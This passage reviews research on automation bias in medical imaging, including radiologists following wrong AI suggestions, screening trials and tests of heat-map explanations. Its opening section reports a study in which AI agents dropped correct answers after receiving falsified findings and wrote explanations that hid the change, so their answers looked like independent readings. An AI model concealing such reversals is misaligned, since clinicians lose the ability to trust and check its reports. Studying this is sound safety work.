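Developers might ask a second AI system to catch such errors, but it may simply accept what the first one reports. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, tested this with four of Anthropic's Claude models working as agents, which means that they could call other software. Each model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images without help. It then received a false finding, either from an image-analysis tool that it could call or in a sentence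 attributed to a radiologist, and answered again. The table shows how often each model gave up an answer that had been correct:

| Model | False finding from the tool | False finding attributed to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The models may have given more weight to a human expert, but the two conditions differed in other ways. The radiologist's supposed finding appeared as ordinary text in the user's message, while the tool's finding was structured data that the model saw only if it called the tool. Sonnet 5 called the tool in only 8 of its 15 cases, so it never saw the false finding in the other 7. The exact rates are also uncertain because there were so few questions.

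Opus 5 seems to have resisted the tool's errors mostly by ignoring the tool, since it gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool's finding was true or false. This makes its resistance less reassuring, because an agent that ignores its tools also gains little from their correct findings. Opus 5 was also the least accurate of the four without help, at 72%, compared with 90% for Haiku 4.5.

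The written explanations seldom mentioned that a model's answer had changed. In one case, Opus 5 first wrote that the diaphragm had its normal domed shape. After being given the false finding, it wrote that the dome was gone and that it agreed with the radiologist. Someone who read only the final answer would take it for an independent reading of the image. Roy and colleagues used another language model to look for any mention of the conflict in such cases. It found none in ten of the eleven groups analyzed and mentions in 2 of 13 cases in the other, though no human checked its judgements.

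An instruction to verify the tool's findings against the image reduced the errors of three models. Haiku 4.5, for example, gave up 50% of its correct answers instead of 83%. None of these reductions was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the models' responses still omitted the conflict.

A safer design would record the second system's answer before giving it the first system's, then use ordinary software to compare the two and alert the radiologist to any difference. This would preserve the disagreement that the written reasons leave out. It would help only if the second system were accurate enough for its disagreements to be worth checking, and these models were wrong on 10% to 28% of questions that random guessing would get right about half the time.

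## Automation bias: what readers do when the software is wrong

In an error of omission, a radiologist misses a tumour that they would have found without the software, because the software didn't mark it. In an error of commission, the radiologist accepts the software's false alarm and recalls a healthy woman. Radiologists also miss tumours and raise false alarms on their own, so an experiment has to estimate what they would have done without the wrong advice, not just count their mistakes.

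Errors of omission are especially hard to notice. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) points out that a missing alert gives the reader no cue to look again. A false alarm at least marks a spot the reader can inspect.

One proposed explanation is that readers search less when software has already analyzed the images. This could happen even when the software is right. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* gives the example of a radiologist who finds a spiky mass in the left breast, sees that the AI has rated it high risk, and stops searching before noticing suspicious calcifications in the right breast.

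Correct advice also builds trust. AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* reports that a program had a near-perfect negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct. But if 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, a program that never marked anything would score 99.5%. A radiologist may see hundreds of correct negative results before a wrong one, and may not learn of the error until the woman comes back with a lump. The researchers argue that radiologists can probably trust low-risk results when women have a mammogram every year, because the few cancers the program missed were mostly small (Diagnostic Imaging (2025)). That argument is weaker in countries where women have mammograms only every two or three years.

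Readers may also see a finding correctly and then discount their own view. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents read 112 mammography examinations, then reassessed them four weeks later, this time seeing the AI's output and their own first answers. The residents changed 9.7% of their BI-RADS assessments and had to choose a reason for each change from a short list that included "trust in AI over initial judgment". The changes helped on balance, with sensitivity for suspicious findings rising from 72.0% to 82.3%. However, the reference standard was two experts' opinion, not pathology, and no group reassessed the images without AI.

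### Wrong BI-RADS suggestions

In the best-known experiment on wrong advice in mammography, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with what the radiologists believed was a new AI system. The researchers had simulated the system, which suggested a BI-RADS assessment (the scale for suspicion of cancer) for each mammogram. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which served to establish the system's credibility, as the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* explains. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

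| Radiologists | Number | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, inexperienced radiologists each correctly rated only two or three of the 12 mammograms that the software had labelled wrongly, while very experienced radiologists each correctly rated five or six. The very experienced group had been working for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

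The 60-percentage-point gap in the first row overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it also includes the benefit of correct ones. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. If the inexperienced group would have rated 60% of mammograms correctly without help, for example, correct suggestions added about 20 points and wrong ones took away about 40.

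Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the other groups to follow suggestions that were too high, an error of commission that could lead to unnecessary biopsies.

The researchers also decided which mammograms would get wrong suggestions. Real software probably makes more of its mistakes on difficult images, where radiologists' own readings are less reliable and they are less likely to catch the error. But a commercial product might not make so many mistakes so soon after a run of correct answers. The interface could also display a heat map, which may have made the suggestions look better supported than a category alone would.

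### Where readers look when the AI misses a cancer

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used a real program and tracked readers' eyes. Ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with Lunit's software, which marked any region that it scored 10 or higher out of 100. The researchers had deliberately included many of the software's mistakes:

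| Software's result | Cases | Readers' median performance without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 14 | Sensitivity 71% | 39% |
| Raised a false alarm | 14 | Specificity 21% | 39% |

(The other cases were 26 cancers that the software marked and 6 healthy women for whom it marked nothing.)

Among experienced readers, the median reader found 10 of the 14 missed cancers alone, but only five or six with the software.

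Oddly, readers became more accurate when the software raised false alarms. One explanation is that they are good at dismissing marks on harmless tissue, and Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes the result as a sign that their scepticism is well judged. But the scores beside the marks may also have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whose mammogram got three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they read it alone, but only two did so with the software. In the Korean study of Lunit's scores, about 5% of screened breasts that scored between 10 and 49 had cancer, so a reader who knew that could reasonably find a 35 reassuring. If many of the 14 false alarms had low scores, the readers may have become more accurate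 by following the software rather than by doubting it.

Both changes in the table mean readers recalled fewer women. They always read the cases without the software first and with it second, and nobody read them twice without it, so readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone. That reluctance would also have lowered their detection of the 26 cancers the software marked, whereas automation bias would not.

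The eye tracking offers some support for the idea that readers search less. When the software missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. When it raised a false alarm, their average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports them for false alarms, as does a passage Hall quotes from the paper, which describes a "quicker, more superficial review" of false marks. Correct results from the software did not change how readers looked at the images.

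These differences are small. Over half a minute, 0.44 instead of 0.47 fixations per second means about one fewer fixation, which seems too little to explain why readers missed four or five more cancers out of 14. An average can hide an important change, such as some readers never looking at the tumour. But some readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writes that the eye tracking "explained the mechanism", which is a stronger claim than these numbers support.

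An earlier eye-tracking study shows how the same habit can help. Twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without AI. With AI, they spent longer looking at actual lesions and their overall accuracy improved, though average sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not clearly change (RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025)). Jessie Gommers, one of the lead authors, said that low AI scores probably reassured the radiologists and high ones made them look again. If so, their attention followed the score, and a wrong score could misdirect it.

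### Trainees and wrong risk estimates

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested whether wrong advice affects trainees' recommendations as well as their diagnoses. They gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, without images. Each description came with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a sentence interpreting it. For each case, some residents saw an estimate that fitted the description and others saw one that was wrong, typically by about 40 percentage points. The residents chose a BI-RADS category and a next step, such as a biopsy.

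| Residents | Decision | Correct with a fitting estimate | Correct with a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 3 | BI-RADS category | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Years 1 to 3 | Next step | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Years 4 and 5 | BI-RADS category | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Years 4 and 5 | Next step | 90.7% | 89.3% |

As the researchers infer, some trainees probably recognized a lesion's features correctly and still let a wrong estimate change their recommendation, but this can't be the main reason for the fall. When a malignant case came with a falsely low estimate, junior residents chose the right next step in only 12 of 25 answers and the right category in only 4 of 25. At most 4 of the 13 wrong recommendations could therefore have followed a correct category, and in the other 9 or more the resident had also chosen the wrong category.

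The junior residents were less confident in the wrong estimates than in the fitting ones, with median ratings of 3 and 4 out of 5, but the wrong estimates still made their decisions much worse. The senior residents rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at a median of 1. Each group had only ten people, and reading a description that already names the findings is easier than finding them on a mammogram. The seniors' resistance may therefore be weaker in practice, especially since Dratsch and colleagues found a large effect even in very experienced radiologists.

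### Moving part of the way

A reader can follow wrong advice without adopting it completely. Aubreville (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI. A simple model treats the final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = own estimate + w × (AI's estimate − own estimate)

The weight an expert gives the AI's estimate, w, is 0 if the expert ignores the AI and 1 if the expert copies it. If the expert's own estimate is 30%, the AI's is 50% and w is 0.3, the final estimate is 36%. A study that counted only complete agreement with the AI would miss this shift of 6 percentage points.

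Aubreville found moderate anchoring of this kind, which grew stronger under time pressure. AI improved the experts' performance overall, but the rate of automation bias, defined as cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement, was 7%. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, though it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied less on the AI. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so confidence in an assisted reading doesn't show that the reader checked it independently.

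### When the answer key is uncertain

All these experiments need a reference standard to decide when the advice is wrong. Baltay and colleagues show how much can depend on that standard. They asked 51 secondary-school students to judge whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, with and without an AI program. They chose the images so that the program agreed with the labels in a public collection on exactly 35. In the AI condition, students answered first, then saw the program's answer, its confidence and a heat map, and could change their answer.

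The program raised the students' accuracy, measured against the public labels, from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the same 50 images without seeing the labels or the program's answers. They placed 23 in an uncertain grade between healthy and diseased. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis. A reader who called all 27 knees diseased would have scored 77.8%.

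Much of the apparent benefit came from the 23 uncertain images. On these, seeing the program's answer changed 116 answers from wrong to right and 26 from right to wrong, if the public labels count as correct. But the researchers had trained the program on labels from the same collection, so the students may mostly have learned how doubtful cases were labeled in that collection.

The measured rate of over-reliance also fell, from 15.6% of answers to 7.8%, partly because the second figure excluded the uncertain images. Over-reliance consisted mostly of accepting false alarms if the researchers counted the uncertain knees as healthy, but entirely of accepting missed disease if they counted them as diseased. The panel's grades aren't necessarily better than the public labels, since its members agreed poorly (kappa 0.18 on the full scale).

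The panel worked without AI, so this study doesn't show what happens when AI-assisted readings become the reference standard. That is a risk for breast density, because radiologists' reports often serve as the reference standard, and agreement rises when radiologists can see the software's grade. Suppose a program grades 100 of 1,000 mammograms differently from an independent panel. If radiologists who see its grades leave 80 of those 100 unchanged, a test against their reports will find only 20 disagreements, and the program's accuracy will appear to be 98% instead of 90%. A new program trained on the same reports would learn many of the old one's errors and still score well against them.

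### Results from screening programmes

The strongest evidence that AI helps overall comes from a Swedish randomized trial called MASAI, which assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. The program sorted examinations by risk, so that one radiologist read some of them and two read the others, and it also marked suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report these results:

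| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The gain in sensitivity was similar in women with dense and non-dense breasts. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

If automation bias had led radiologists to overlook many visible cancers, interval cancers should have increased. There were 82 with AI and 93 without, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. A large increase is therefore unlikely, but the trial doesn't prove a decrease.

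The rise in sensitivity also doesn't show how many women benefited. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 of 420 cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without it. Screening with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding some of them early may have saved lives, while others might never have harmed the woman, but both kinds raise sensitivity.

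General radiologists read about 70% of US screening mammograms. A study led by Matthew McCabe of the software company DeepHealth found that after US clinics introduced the company's software, the cancers these radiologists detected rose from 3.76 to 4.99 per 1,000 examinations, close to the 4.76 that breast specialists achieved with it (Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*). The general radiologists' recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.4%, or about 11 extra recalls for each extra cancer detected. The specialists' detection rate didn't change significantly.

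That study is large, with more than 577,000 mammograms from 109 sites (Axente (2026), in *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients*). However, it compared performance before and after the software was introduced (*Multistage AI-driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance*), so other changes over that time could have contributed to any difference.

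The radiologists also had help from a breast specialist, who could review the images if the software rated an examination suspicious and the radiologist didn't recall the woman. This review can catch cancers that a radiologist wrongly dismissed, but not those that the software missed, because the specialist only sees examinations that the software rated suspicious. The researchers had no data on interval cancers, so the study can't show whether radiologists missed more of the tumours that the software left unmarked.

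### How AI can help overall and still cause misses

Pesapane sets this study beside the one by Taib and colleagues and argues that the human reader reconciles their opposite results. The reader matters, but the same readers with the same habits could produce both results, depending on how often the software is wrong:

change in cancers found = (cancers marked × rise in detection) − (cancers missed by the software × fall in detection)

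Suppose that a mark on a cancer raises readers' detection by 15 percentage points, and that detection falls by 32 points when the software misses the cancer, as in the study by Taib and colleagues. For every 100 cancers, the results would be:

| Cancers the software misses | Gained through correct marks | Lost through missing marks | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.5 | 3.2 | +10.3 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 6.4 | +5.6 |
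| 35 | 9.8 | 11.2 | −1.4 |

The last row has the same proportion of missed cancers as the test set that Taib and colleagues used, 14 of 40. Including so many of the software's errors makes it easier to study how readers respond to them, but it also makes the test set a poor guide to the software's overall effect.

Automation bias can make a radiologist miss a cancer only if they would have found it alone, so it also matters which cancers the software misses. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a Google system missed 46% of cancers in UK screening data with 39 months of follow-up, a larger share than in the test set. But the first human reader missed 56%, and many of the missed tumours were probably too small to see at the time, or not yet there.

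Such a system misses 46 of every 100 cancers. Suppose that readers working alone would find 15% of those, about seven, and that using the system makes them overlook half of the seven. They would lose three or four cancers, but they would gain about eight if correct marks raised their detection of the other 54 by 15 percentage points. In the study by Taib and colleagues, the median reader working alone could find 71% of the cancers the software missed, so using the software could make readers overlook many more.

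Software errors are rarer in ordinary screening than in these experiments. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and Taib and colleagues used cases in which the software was wrong 47% of the time. Radiologists who keep noticing mistakes may become more careful, but in a clinic they may see very few and relax, which might make each error more dangerous. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists used to good performance might overlook a change after an update to the software or the mammography machine.

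Cancer was also far more common in the experiments. Two-thirds of Taib and colleagues' cases were cancers, compared with about 0.4% in North American screening. Harvard researcher Jeremy Wolfe, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), says readers tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The 32-point fall could therefore be larger or smaller in practice.

Software with a net benefit can still harm some patients. In the table's middle row, readers find 12 more cancers because of the software's marks but miss about six that they would have found alone. The women who benefit are not the women who are harmed, and a trial that reports only totals can't identify the six whose cancers were missed.

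Detection software may not bring a net benefit. Pesapane recalls that US hospitals widely adopted an earlier generation of this software for mammograms, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not show the expected benefit.

### Wrong density grades and wrong kidney probabilities

None of these experiments gave radiologists a wrong density grade or a wrong probability that a renal mass was cancer. The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is the closest to density grading because it also tested a suggested category. In the CureMetrix density experiment, most radiologists nearly always accepted the displayed grade, but the researchers had not planted any errors. They could have tested automation bias by taking mammograms on which a panel agreed, moving the displayed grade up or down one category in a random fifth of them, and counting how many altered grades radiologists accepted.

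Radiologists might accept even more wrong density grades than wrong BI-RADS assessments, because density has no independent reference standard that would reveal an error. They would be more likely to err by anchoring on the displayed grade than by searching the image less, since dense tissue is easy to see.

The radiologist usually knows where to look when assessing a renal mass, so the danger is again in misjudging what is there. The general radiologists had much to gain from the network that Dai and colleagues tested, but they would also have little basis for rejecting its wrong answers.

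Radiologists might not learn from the software's mistakes. If the software wrongly calls a mass malignant and a surgeon removes it, pathology will reveal the error within days. If it wrongly calls a cancer benign and the patient goes on surveillance without a biopsy, the mass may grow slowly for years. During that time, the wrong answer will look correct and may increase the radiologist's trust in the software.

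## Whether explanations help readers reject wrong advice

Developers often add an explanation, such as a heat map or a list of findings, hoping radiologists will notice when the software is wrong. Testing this requires comparing readers who see only the advice with readers who also see the explanation. With the explanation, readers should accept correct advice more often and reject wrong advice more often. If they accept both more often, or reject both more often, the explanation has only changed how much they trust the software.

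Overall accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose that readers answer a yes-or-no question, so rejecting the advice means choosing the opposite answer:

| | No explanation | Explanation X | Explanation Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 40% | 60% | 25% |
| Accuracy if 10% of the advice is wrong | 78% | 85% | 84% |
| Accuracy if 30% of the advice is wrong | 74% | 75% | 82% |

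When the software is seldom wrong, readers who see X are the most accurate, although they catch fewer of the software's errors than readers who see no explanation.

### Why trust and satisfaction ratings are a poor test

Many studies measure how much clinicians say they trust the software. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) reviewed ten such studies in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*. Explanations raised trust in five and had no significant effect in three, while in the other two the effect depended on the explanation. More trust helps only when the advice is right. In one of the studies, Naiseh and colleagues tested explanations with 41 practitioners making chemotherapy decisions. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

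Trust can also change without any change in decisions. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024), 20 radiologists assessed lung nodules on seven CT scans each, first alone and then with AI. Half also saw a list of each nodule's features, such as diameter and margin. Two radiologists had written these lists by hand, so they did not show how the model reached its results. Trust fell in the group that saw the lists, but its members changed their assessments about as often as the others did. The experiment was too small to detect a modest difference in behaviour.

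Readers' trust ratings may mostly reflect whether the software agrees with them. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, showed Grad-CAM heat maps of bone X-rays to 12 UK radiographers qualified to write reports. The radiographers trusted the system more when the map matched where they had already located the problem, and almost none would have changed a diagnosis. Readers would presumably also trust a map that confirmed their mistake.

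Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, asked 33 physicians and medical students to rate eight kinds of explanation for chest X-ray diagnoses. Participants saw one correct and one wrong diagnosis with each kind, and half of them trusted the wrong ones. They gave the highest ratings to a box around the abnormality combined with a written report, which averaged 4.18 out of 5 for understandability, but 32% of the diagnoses they made with it were false and another 20% partly false.

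Heat maps scored 2.73 for understandability, below the 3.24 for no explanation, and led to the most false diagnoses. But with only one wrong diagnosis per method, a single difficult image could account for that result. Only about four of the participants were radiologists.

### Six radiologists and 60 altered recommendations

The most direct test in mammography is *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (2026), by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read the same 200 examinations three times, at least a month apart: first without AI, then with AI recommendations similar to BI-RADS assessments, and finally with the recommendations and Grad-CAM heat maps.

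Without telling the radiologists, the researchers moved 30% of the recommendations up or down by one category. That made 60 altered examinations, or 360 readings by the six radiologists in each AI condition. In half of these, the radiologist saw the advice before deciding. In the other half, the radiologist decided first and could then revise:

| | AI alone | AI with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice shown first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
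| Gave up a correct reading for wrong advice shown second | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The second row probably understates how often radiologists gave up correct readings, because it includes cases where the first reading was already wrong. If about 86% of first readings were correct, as in the unaided session, the rates would be about 39% without heat maps and 20% with them.

When wrong advice was shown first, the two least experienced radiologists followed it in 41.7% of readings without heat maps and 20.0% with them. For the two most experienced, the rate fell from 30.0% to about one in six (from 18 readings to about 10). AuntMinnieEurope describes the reduction in every group as significant at p < 0.01, but that seems too strong for the most experienced pair. In a simple paired test, a net change of eight readings would reach that level only if no reading changed in the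 other direction.

### Would heat maps help as much with real errors?

The radiologists always used the heat maps the third time they saw each mammogram. They had more practice with the cases by then, and they may have noticed in the second session that some of the recommendations were odd. Either could have made them follow wrong advice less often, even without heat maps. The researchers could have separated the effect of the heat maps from these other effects by giving half of the radiologists the heat maps in the second session and the other half in the third.

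The experiment also needs to show that radiologists still accepted correct advice. On the unaltered examinations, their accuracy was 86.2% when they read alone and 90.1% with AI and heat maps. This suggests that AI and heat maps together helped, but isolating the effect of the heat maps requires a comparison with AI alone. If accuracy with AI alone had been 92%, for example, the heat maps would have led readers to reject some correct advice as well.

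A bigger problem is that the heat maps may have revealed the alterations. Suppose the model rates a mass as category 4 (suspicious) and marks it in red. The researchers then change the displayed category to 3 (probably benign). If they leave the heat map as it was, the radiologist sees a reassuring category next to a map that strongly marks the mass, and may doubt the category.

When a model itself misjudges a mass, the category and the heat map come from the same mistaken calculation, so they are much less likely to conflict. On chest X-rays, Chapagai and colleagues found that adding heat maps to confidence scores barely helped separate a network's correct answers from its errors. Making a new map for the altered category would not fully solve the problem, because the map would explain a category the model had not chosen. A fairer test would use the model's own errors, as Taib and colleagues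 did in their eye-tracking study, and show them with and without heat maps.

Another useful control would be a false explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the reasons for the software's insulin doses in ten cases without telling the clinicians. A mammography experiment could do the same by showing the heat map from another examination. If radiologists rejected as much wrong advice with the wrong map as with the right one, the benefit would come from looking at the image again, not from what the map showed.

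The Milan researchers acknowledge that half of their cases were cancers and that the AI was wrong far more often than a deployed system would be. They present the study as evidence of the direction of the effect, not of how often such errors occur in screening.

### The two odds ratios

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The odds ratio compares the odds of following wrong advice with and without the heat maps. For advice shown first, the counts give:

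odds ratio = (32/148) / (65/115) ≈ 0.38

The researchers' model, which adjusted for other factors, gave an odds ratio of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71). That would reduce a rate of 36.1% to about 24%, not 17.8%. For advice shown second, the odds ratio is 0.41 from the counts and 0.61 from the model.

The adjustment weakened the effect, which is odd because the same radiologists read the same examinations in both conditions, so there should have been little imbalance to correct. Allowing for differences between readers and between cases also tends to move an odds ratio further from 1, but these moved closer to it.

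If the readings counted in the table are treated as independent, they give a confidence interval of about 0.24 to 0.62, twice as wide as the reported one on the logarithmic scale used for odds ratios. Halving the width would take about four times as many readings. Pairing the readings could narrow the interval somewhat, but probably not by half. The model may therefore have included other readings, such as those of the unaltered examinations, and 0.56 may measure something slightly different from following altered advice.

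### Mixed results elsewhere

In the scoping review by Jackson and colleagues, 13 studies measured whether explanations changed clinicians' performance with AI. Five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Two of those three also found better overall performance, as could happen with explanation X in the first table. The review included only studies with at least 30 participants, so it would have excluded an experiment as small as the Milan one.

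There is little other evidence from mammography. Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, reviewed 14 studies and found none that tested the effect of explanations on readers. They seem to have missed at least one, *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, in which four radiologists classified 200 cropped images of suspicious lesions. The radiologists read the images twice without help before the aided reading, so the study has the same problem with reading order as the Milan one. The review also cites a benchmark in which the hottest point of a Grad-CAM map was on the lesion only 41% of the time. A radiologist who rejected the advice whenever such a map missed the lesion would also reject a lot of correct advice.

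*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, another review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The last gain was not statistically significant.

Some favourable studies never tested wrong advice, so they show only that explanations can help clinicians accept good advice. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave more than 200 physicians correct advice about chest X-rays, with or without marks showing where the problem was. The marks raised accuracy by about 5.7 percentage points among internal and emergency medicine physicians. Radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI decision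 support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also used only correct advice, as its authors acknowledge.

### Earlier studies of wrong advice

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave US hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI advice came from deliberately biased models, including one that favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The accompanying heat maps could mark areas unrelated to the disease, such as bone, which might have helped clinicians notice that something was wrong.

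Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. Biased advice lowered it to 61.7%, or to 63.9% when the clinicians also saw heat maps, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The difference of about 2 points was not significant. Even if the difference was real, the heat maps restored only about a fifth of the lost accuracy. Most of the clinicians were not radiologists, and specialists might have made better use of the maps.

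*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays. Local explanations marked the relevant area of the image, while global ones showed similar images from earlier cases. (Other researchers use "global" for a description of the whole model.) According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight cases with a simulated assistant about as accurate as an expert.

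When the advice was correct, physicians made the right diagnosis in 92.8% of cases with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. Local explanations helped physicians use correct advice but protected them no better than global ones against wrong advice. Paul Yi, one of the senior researchers, said that physicians tended to trust the AI more quickly with local explanations, whether or not it was right (Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*). The physicians were not always aware that the type of explanation had affected them, so asking them which type they preferred would not have revealed the problem.

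### When explanations seem to help

Explanations may do more to prevent false alarms than missed disease. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease. If that figure is their sensitivity, specificity was about 77% with explanations and 68% without, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms.

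This makes sense, because a radiologist can look at a marked spot and decide that it is a rib or a blood vessel, whereas a missed tumour usually has no mark to check. The Milan experiment doesn't show whether heat maps help with such misses, since its readers got a map even when the researchers had lowered the category.

The reader also has to be able to check the part of the answer that is wrong. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* tested explanations of software that determines how far a cancer has spread. When the explanation marked individual lesions, radiologists could check each one on the scan, but they couldn't check how the software had combined them into a stage. Radiologists most trusted the explanation that most closely followed clinical reasoning. That trust is risky if the familiar reasoning starts from a false finding.

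In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), explanations improved participants' performance when the explanation and the AI's advice were both correct or both incorrect. But when the advice was wrong and the explanation contained correct information, participants were more likely to agree with the advice. For example, an AI might correctly describe a renal mass as smooth and well defined, then wrongly call it benign. A radiologist who checks the description will find it accurate, but some cancers also look like this.

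Written reasoning can still improve accuracy overall. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes an experiment in which radiologists received advice from the language model GPT-4, with its errors left in. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis or a list of five possibilities. Researchers would need to analyze the cases with wrong advice separately to find out whether these radiologists were also better at rejecting errors.

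The effect of experience differed between studies. In the study by Gaube and colleagues, the clearest benefit was among physicians without specialist training, but they saw only correct advice. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations of low-certainty advice helped experts but not non-experts, perhaps because only the experts could judge them. In the Milan study, wrong decisions fell by the most percentage points among less experienced radiologists, but they started from a higher rate. The number fell by roughly half in both the least and the most experienced groups.

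### Explanations or validation?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue that clinicians should not rely on current explanations to justify individual decisions. A heat map doesn't show what the model found in the marked area, so people tend to assume the model used what they would have used. A map over the relevant part of a lung can then seem to confirm a diagnosis that the model reached for a bad reason. The explanation may also misrepresent how the model reached its diagnosis, so both the diagnosis and the explanation can be wrong.

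Ghassemi and colleagues propose relying on thorough validation instead, including tests on patients from other hospitals. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanisms they only partly understand, because trials have shown that the drugs work. The researchers still see a use for explanations in development and auditing, where people can look for patterns across many cases. If heat maps often mark text at the edge of the X-ray, for instance, the developers have found a fault, even if no single map proves much.

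Validation measures a model's average performance, but a radiologist has to decide about one patient. Explanations help with this limitation only if they can identify the patients for whom the model is wrong. Current heat maps have been poor at this in tests on real errors, and the Milan result may depend on how the researchers created the errors.

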